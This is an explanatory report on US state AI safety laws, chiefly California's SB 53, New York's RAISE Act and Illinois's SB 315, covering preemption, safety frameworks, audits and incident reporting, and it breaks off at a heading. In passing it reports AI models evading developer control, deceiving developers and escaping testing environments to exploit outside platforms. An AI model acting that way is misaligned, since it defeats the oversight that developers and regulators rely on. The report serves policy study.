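# AI safety obligations created by states, provinces and cities, and what federal preemption would remove

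## What is a subnational AI safety obligation, and why did states write them first?

A subnational AI safety obligation is an enforceable legal duty, created by a state, province, region, county or city, that is meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. These duties bind developers, the companies that build AI models, and deployers, the people and organisations that use those models or offer them to others. Governments also bind themselves through rules on the AI they buy.

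The US Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, and most binding duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

### Duties, guidance and promises

A duty is an obligation only if someone can enforce it. Usually a state attorney general can sue for a penalty, but an agency may also be able to fine the company, an employee to sue over retaliation, or a purchasing office to refuse a contract. Guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is not an obligation because companies are free to ignore it. Voluntary promises are not obligations either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS,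 reports that twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. No regulator can penalise a company for breaking those commitments.

The line between binding and voluntary rules is not always clear. Texas's AI act protects a company from liability if it has substantially complied with NIST's framework, so following a voluntary framework can determine the outcome of a court case (DLA Piper, 2025). Statutes can also include provisions that are not binding. California's frontier law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but expressly does not require them to.

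That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, defined as one whose annual revenue with its affiliates exceeds $500 million, still writes its own framework, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to follow it.

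Whether a duty concerns safety is more a matter of judgment. The frontier laws centre on catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Other state and city duties address smaller and more frequent harms, such as a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager or a faulty automated decision about someone's job. Those are safety duties too, because they require someone to look for a danger, disclose it or limit it, unlike rules on copyright or on tax breaks for data centres.

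### Washington, the states and the cities

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, so a state needs no federal permission to legislate for the health and safety of its residents. Of the powers on that list, regulating commerce between the states matters most for AI. Cities and counties have only the powers that their state's constitution and statutes give them; a broad grant of such powers is called home rule. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) mentions some tools that no state has, such as export controls on AI chips and visa rules for foreign researchers.

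Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher government. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state AI laws, and it can choose how far to go. Take the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, the statutory term for an event that a frontier developer must report to a state agency. California allows 15 days and Illinois 72 hours. Suppose that Congress set a deadline of seven days:

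- Under floor preemption the federal rule is a minimum. California's weaker deadline would fall and Illinois's stricter one would stand.
- Under ceiling preemption no state may require more than the federal rule does. Illinois could no longer insist on 72 hours, and seven days would be the rule everywhere.
- Blanket preemption bars state AI rules as a class. Both state deadlines would fall, and they would fall even if Congress had set no deadline of its own.

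A preempting statute often carries a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that remain in force. Lawmakers can disagree about what to exempt. In 2022, Californians in Congress resisted a federal privacy bill because they worried it would protect their constituents less well than California's own privacy act. The parties also disagreed over a clause exempting that act from preemption, and the session ended before the bill could pass. Brookings notes that some analyses had found the federal bill more protective than California's act.

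States also preempt their cities' AI rules. Opponents of state AI laws object to a patchwork of fifty regimes, and state legislatures have accepted the same argument against local rules. Texas's act nullifies every city and county ordinance that regulates AI, which DLA Piper says is meant to prevent a local patchwork. The Austin Chronicle reports that Austin has since retreated from formal policy to internal regulation. SB 53 displaces only local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

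### An older pattern: data-breach notification

States were regulating technology ahead of Congress before they took up AI. In September 2002 California enacted a law, in force from July 2003, that requires businesses to notify residents when an intruder obtains their unencrypted personal data. When fraudsters obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company wrote in early 2005 to about 35,000 Californians, whom the law required it to notify. After officials elsewhere objected, it also wrote to people in the rest of the country. Other states copied the law, and in 2018 Alabama became the last of the fifty to do so. Congress has passed notification rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but no general law, so a company with customers nationwide must still follow fifty state statutes.

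So a state law can set national practice for two decades without a federal law replacing it. AI rules differ from breach notification rules, though, because breach notices go to identifiable residents and a company can vary them by state. A frontier developer generally trains one model for the whole country, and people in Ohio can read a safety framework that it publishes to satisfy California. One state's AI rule therefore reaches further, which strengthens both the case for the rule and the objection that one state is governing the others.

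The pattern repeated with AI partly because Congress did not legislate. Brookings found that by June 2024 Congress had held many hearings but passed no AI safety legislation, and that federal action had come almost entirely from the executive branch, whose regulatory powers are limited. The 10^26 threshold itself came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which CSIS identifies as the reference point for most of the state bills. A president can rescind a predecessor's executive order, and Biden's successor rescinded this one.

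California was also unusually well placed to regulate AI. It was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a *Forbes* list and produced 14.5% of the country's GDP, which meant few developers could afford to leave its market. One party held the governorship and wide majorities in both chambers of the legislature.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was the first bill at either state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, write Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some costly adaptations of them. Parts of it survive in later laws, including published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The California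 Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also contained several things that no later frontier law has kept:

- Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, record the source of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut the customer off.
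- A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat. For a model just over the $100 million line that means $10 million and $30 million. Damages came on top.
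- A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations that updated the bill's thresholds.

The shutdown duty alarmed people who release open models, which anyone can download and alter. It applied only to copies that the developer controlled, which partly addresses their concern. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that many altered copies, including those held by other people, would not cause critical harm. Critics of the cluster rules feared surveillance and the forced sharing of business information between competitors. According to CSIS, even the strictest lawmakers negotiating the European Union's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties on computing providers.

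Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the $100 million cost threshold was fixed in the statute, so a dangerous model that cost less would not have been covered, whatever computing threshold the agency set. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Colorado's AI act of 2024 does use that criterion. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains, it regulates "high-risk" systems rather than frontier developers as such.

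Newsom did not dispute the state's right to act. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence.

### The California Report and the laws that followed

Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for the evidence. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, neither endorses nor opposes any bill. It starts from the premise that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information on their safety practices and testing, and the law protects whistleblowers and gives outside evaluators a safe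 harbour. It also recommends a system for reporting harms that appear after release. Officials should be able to revise thresholds, or replace computing power with another measure.

SB 1047 required developers to prevent critical harm and held them accountable if they failed, while the report focuses on making the risks visible to others. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms already observed, so they did not take Newsom's call for evidence as a reason to wait for a disaster.

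Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report in July 2025, presenting it as a way to codify voluntary agreements developers had already made. The bill was scaled back before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added annual outside audits from 2030 to carry out the report's advice on third-party assessment. By September the audits were gone, the revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final bill also lacks the safe harbour for outside evaluators.

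Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The new law differs mainly in the kind of duty it imposes, and does little to meet his original objection. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for the richest developers, and legislators acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks that would need further legislation.

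New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have revived the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, Phillips-Robins and Singer report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's disclosure model. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois restored the outside audits that California had dropped. The Daily Herald quoted Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so.

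Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard. That is fair for definitions, but the laws still differ on audits, whistleblowers and reporting deadlines, and in early December 2026 only California's is in force. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. The Illinois audits are the main exception so far.

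The table compares these laws with Texas's broader act, whose scope and dates come from Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2025). SB 53 sets no delayed start, so it applies from California's default date, the 1 January after enactment. CSIS instead gives January 2027, which is when the state's own annual reports begin.

| Law | Date | Main duty | Who is bound | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
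| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Prevent critical harm; shutdown capability; audits | Developers of covered models, computing-cluster operators, auditors | Never |
| Texas HB 149 | Signed 22 June 2025 | Disclosure, consent and compliance rules | Developers, deployers, government bodies | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Publish safety information; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2026 |
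| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Chiefly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | As in California, plus annual outside audits and registration with the state | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

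## What must frontier developers publish, and who checks it?

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine says they use the "same core regulatory template", and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks. A company that meets California's publication rules has therefore done most of the paperwork for New York and Illinois. The laws differ more in who checks compliance. California relies mainly on what the developer reports, New York has given the work to an office in its financial regulator, and Illinois requires the developer to hire an outside auditor.

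### Which developers the laws reach

A computing test decides whether a company is a frontier developer at all, and a revenue test decides whether it is a large one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold.

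A developer must also count the computing it uses after the first training run for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, before the model is finished.

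These laws probably do not cover someone who downloads another company's frontier model and modifies it. The definition that the New York State Assembly (2026) adopted from California depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use", and most modifications need only a tiny fraction of the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The $500 million revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a parent with it. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory can raise billions of dollars, spend them on training and stay below the threshold until its sales are high enough.

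### The framework

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten matters. Three concern how the company judges danger: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, and the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it widely itself. Five are organisational: internal governance, incident response, the use of outside assessors, the standards the company draws on, and when to revise the framework. The other two are the security of unreleased model weights, which a thief could copy and run, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

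None of the laws sets a minimum for any of the ten. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no current rule sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The state holds developers to thresholds and safeguards they choose themselves, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break.

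New York's wording is slightly more demanding. In California, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter, while under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York text does not take effect until January 2027, so no court has decided whether the difference matters.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to approve it. Under that wording, a company could loosen a safeguard and explain the change weeks later.

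### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For every frontier developer, large or not, the report gives:

- the company's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and kinds of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

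Most companies would include these facts in their product documentation anyway. The safety information comes from additional requirements for large developers, who must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may publish these summaries in a system card or model card, the document that developers commonly release with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

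Under the statutes, a company releases, or "deploys", a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

The laws require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the state office has to agree to the change. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, and the laws do not specify what an assessment must contain. A developer that made none would have no summaries to send, but it would still have to explain in its published framework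 how it assesses and manages internal risks.

### False statements and redactions

All three laws forbid every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban extends beyond the documents that the laws require, so on its face it covers blog posts and executives' interviews.

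Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers make the initial decision about what to remove, and neither California nor New York requires them to file the unredacted framework or transparency report with the state.

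### A developer below the revenue line

An independent company that had revenue of $200 million last year and has just trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. In California it must still publish the basic transparency report, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and let employees who work on those risks report dangers without retaliation. It does not have to write a framework, publish risk assessments or send summaries about internal use to the state.

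The company would face few penalties for breaching its remaining publication duties. SB 53's penalty clause, which appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies only to "a large frontier developer". New York's penalty clause and Illinois's main one have the same limit. The attorney general could not obtain these penalties if the company released its model without a transparency report or misled the public about the model's dangers.

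The company would still face some legal risk. In California, an employee could sue over retaliation. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might try a general consumer-protection statute, though that route is less certain. A smaller developer's duty to publish is weak if judged by whether anyone can enforce it.

If the company grows and takes in $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer in all three states in January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It then needs a framework, and in Illinois the audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer.

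### The three laws compared

Sources differ on New York's penalties because the legislature rewrote the act within months. Governor Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment, S 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Some sources still use the original text. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million, under a section number that now belongs to the reporting rules. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* describes the original coverage test, which depended on whether a developer spent more than $100 million on computing.

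The amendment replaced both provisions. The current text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The table uses this text.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
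| Receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
| Outside check | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | As in California, with a dedicated state office | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
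| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement |
| First public report by the state | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Only an attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The amounts are maximums, which vary with the severity of the violation. They are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The publicity of a lawsuit may deter a company more than the penalty does.

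### Two California laws without a computing threshold

California also requires disclosures from developers of much smaller models. Under AB 2013, according to the California Legislature's summary, the developer of a generative AI system must post documentation about its training data before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. The first postings were due by 1 January 2026, and the duty applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

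SB 942 concerns the origin of images, video and audio, and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden markers in such content when their systems produce it, offer users the option of a visible label, and supply a free tool for detecting content that came from the system. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately.

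Neither law requires a developer to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe. A researcher might use a training-data summary to judge whether a model was trained on hazardous biology, but that is a side effect of a law with broader aims.

### Who checks in California and New York

In California, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties, and must disclose in its transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that none were involved.

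The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, but SB 53 does not authorize it to inspect a developer's records or test a model. The attorney general can sue, but needs some reason to suspect a violation. That reason is most likely to come from an employee, a journalist, or an outside researcher who compares what a company published with what its model does.

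New York's office has more means to oversee developers. The amended act makes it responsible for implementing the law and places it in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. The office decides what information the statement must contain.

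The office will also publish a yearly report from 2028. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the report includes whatever the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, not just a count of incidents, along with any changes it recommends to the law. A permanent staff could compare companies' filings and notice omissions. However, the framework, reporting and penalty rules don't require the office to verify what developers write, so how well filings are checked will depend largely on whom the department hires and what it chooses to ask.

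### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large frontier developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as part of a wider move from disclosure to independent verification.

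The Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can impose security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restricting note-taking and forbidding copying. These conditions protect model weights and trade secrets, but they could make it hard for an auditor to check an argument against the evidence after leaving the premises.

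The auditor then writes a signed report. It has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the method of the audit and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

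Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Those officials can request access to the report, but the act allows the same redactions when they do. The state therefore has no clear right under the audit provisions to read the full version. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

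An audit of this kind can establish that a company promised to test whether a model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test. It is less suited to finding that the promised test was too easy, because the audit checks compliance and the developer wrote much of what it has to comply with. The audit is not required to cover incident reporting or employee protections, which are in other parts of the act. An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but it may provide evidence for one, since a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation.

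### Are there enough auditors?

Few companies pass both coverage tests, so Illinois will need only a small number of audits each year, but auditors who are both qualified and independent may be hard to find. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and many of those experts work or have worked for the developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns much of its income from testing a developer's models could also audit that developer.

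Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, and it does not license auditors or keep an approved list. California is building parts of a system for approving auditors, without requiring anyone to use it. Moses reports that SB 813 creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, starting in 2029.

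The state deadlines are poorly aligned. The Illinois duty begins about eight months after California's approval criteria are due, but a year before California's registry is. LawAI describes a federal draft that would set up its own auditing regime, but the draft is not law. It is unclear whether enough competent auditors will be ready by 2028, and the first auditors may have to settle basic questions of method that financial auditors settled long ago.

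### Evidence since January 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is no official evidence yet on how it is working. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on incidents, and the attorney general on employees' disclosures. Both reports will contain anonymised totals, and the law does not require either to assess whether companies followed their frameworks. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot check a developer's published documents against these confidential filings.

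A state penalty would require a civil suit, so enforcement should eventually appear in court records. Until then, it is hard to tell whether developers are responding to the law or continuing what they already did. The largest developers published frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so another framework published in 2026 is not necessarily a result of the law. Better evidence would be a company publishing its first framework, a framework becoming more specific, or a company keeping a commitment when breaking it would have saved money.

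*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other contributors, examines how to implement SB 53. It presents the law as an answer to a dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can guide later rules.

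The report, published on 10 November 2026, identifies several basic choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also finds that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a "trust but verify" policy, mostly in verification. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless regard the law as a critical first step.

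Some of the writers have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 California report that proposed the approach and has since joined the developer Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their experience makes the account better informed, but their stake means it is not a detached evaluation.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market institute, also supports the basic design. His *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He also credits the approach with holding developers to safety commitments. He favours disclosure over detailed state standards, but his argument does not show that the disclosures are accurate.

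Moses asserts in a post that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, such as cases in which models acted against instructions. He cites no systematic comparison, so his claim is better treated as a reason to check the reports than as a measure of how bad they are.

California's government has already concluded that disclosure is not enough. On 18 November 2026, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They propose that:

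- the state should set baseline safety standards, and independent testers should verify a model throughout training, development and deployment
- companies should maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

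The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Two years earlier, the same governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty and outside audits. The new proposals are not law. Moses notes that California bills normally take effect the following January, and that a faster start requires a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the budget or emergency powers.

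Given the pace of change Bailey describes, a fixed safety standard could become obsolete while legislators are still debating it. That pace also weakens a system that waits for yearly reports before deciding what to require. The choice between them depends partly on whether a state can write standards that an agency can revise quickly, and whether that agency can recruit people who understand the models.

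### Do computing thresholds miss dangerous models?

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models can be as dangerous as large ones, applies equally to the three enacted laws. Training computation is an indirect measure of danger. A model designed for biology might give more help to someone making a pathogen than a much larger general model would, and it may not count as a foundation model. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If a given ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today and the computation needed halves in a year, next year's equivalent model takes 0.8 × 10^26 and falls outside the laws. The laws also don't count the computation a model uses while answering questions or carrying out tasks.

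The California legislature conceded part of this in SB 53's findings, but left smaller companies out to avoid burdening them. IBM and Meta raised a similar concern when they opposed New York's earlier bill, saying it would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million on training.

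Defenders of a computing threshold reply that a developer can estimate the computing for a training run in advance but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions to consider whether a company can know beforehand that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test does poorly on all three criteria. A law that used one would also have to specify which abilities matter and who runs the tests, and a developer might have an incentive to test less thoroughly.

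If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, disclosures about those models also give governments some warning before cheaper models catch up. This reasoning fits SB 53's stated aim of tracking the frontier. But the warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and the law imposes no safety duties on the cheaper models. The reasoning also fails for specialised models, whose dangerous abilities may never have appeared in a larger general model.

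States can revise the threshold, though slowly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office and the Illinois agency may recommend updates in their yearly reports.

The computing threshold is easier to defend as a way of choosing which developers to question first than as a test of which models are dangerous. Legislators could keep it for the most expensive duties and add a lighter duty based on capabilities. For example, a developer whose model performs well on a recognised test of biological weapons knowledge would have to disclose the result. California's November proposals would go further by applying baseline standards to all AI developers. That would cover the small, specialised models that Newsom worried about in 2024, but also many companies whose models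 pose no comparable danger.

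## Which AI incidents must be reported to a state?

Officials can learn from incident reports what an AI system did, in addition to what its developer planned in a safety framework. California has collected such reports on self-driving cars since 2014, and even a dented bumper has to be reported. The frontier laws set a far higher threshold. A developer has to report only if someone dies or is hurt, if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

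### Self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began issuing permits to test self-driving cars on public roads in September 2014. Its regulations required companies to report, within ten days, any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone, whoever was at fault. On the form, the company gives the time and place, the people and vehicles involved, the injuries and damage, the weather, whether the car was driving itself, and a written account of what happened. The DMV posts the forms on its website under the company's name.

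Companies also had to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails and gives up control, or when the test driver must take over for safety. The report included the miles each car drove in self-driving mode and, for each disengagement, the date, the road type, the cause and who or what started it.

In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) studied 26 collision reports from the first two and a half years. Most commonly, a human driver rear-ended the self-driving car, usually at low speed. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) also used the disengagement reports and traced 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning system.

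The causes listed in those reports are more useful than the totals. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu recorded six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,000 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, recorded 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,000. By that measure Baidu's car was better, although Waymo had driven thirteen times as far and was already carrying a few passengers in Arizona with nobody at the wheel. A company can improve its rate by testing on easy streets or by taking a narrow view of when safety required the driver to step in, which the regulations left it to judge. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt tests more safely but reports more disengagements per mile.

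The system's most serious failure involved a collision report. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had relied on the video to show what happened, played it over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging. More than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging by then.

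On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permit to operate. California issues no permit to build or release a frontier model, so it has nothing similar to suspend.

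In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies across the country to report crashes involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which California's testing rules did not cover. Companies had one day to report the worst crashes, including those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian. They reported lesser crashes of self-driving cars monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can withhold the written account of a crash from the public as confidential business information. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. Companies also no longer had to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, or driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. NHTSA relaxed these requirements without a vote in Congress, and California's separate requirements stayed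 in force.

California has been changing its own rules as driverless cars move from testing to paid service, where companies never had to report disengagements. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more frequent reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and block the road, alongside collision reports. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV.

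### The four kinds of critical safety incident

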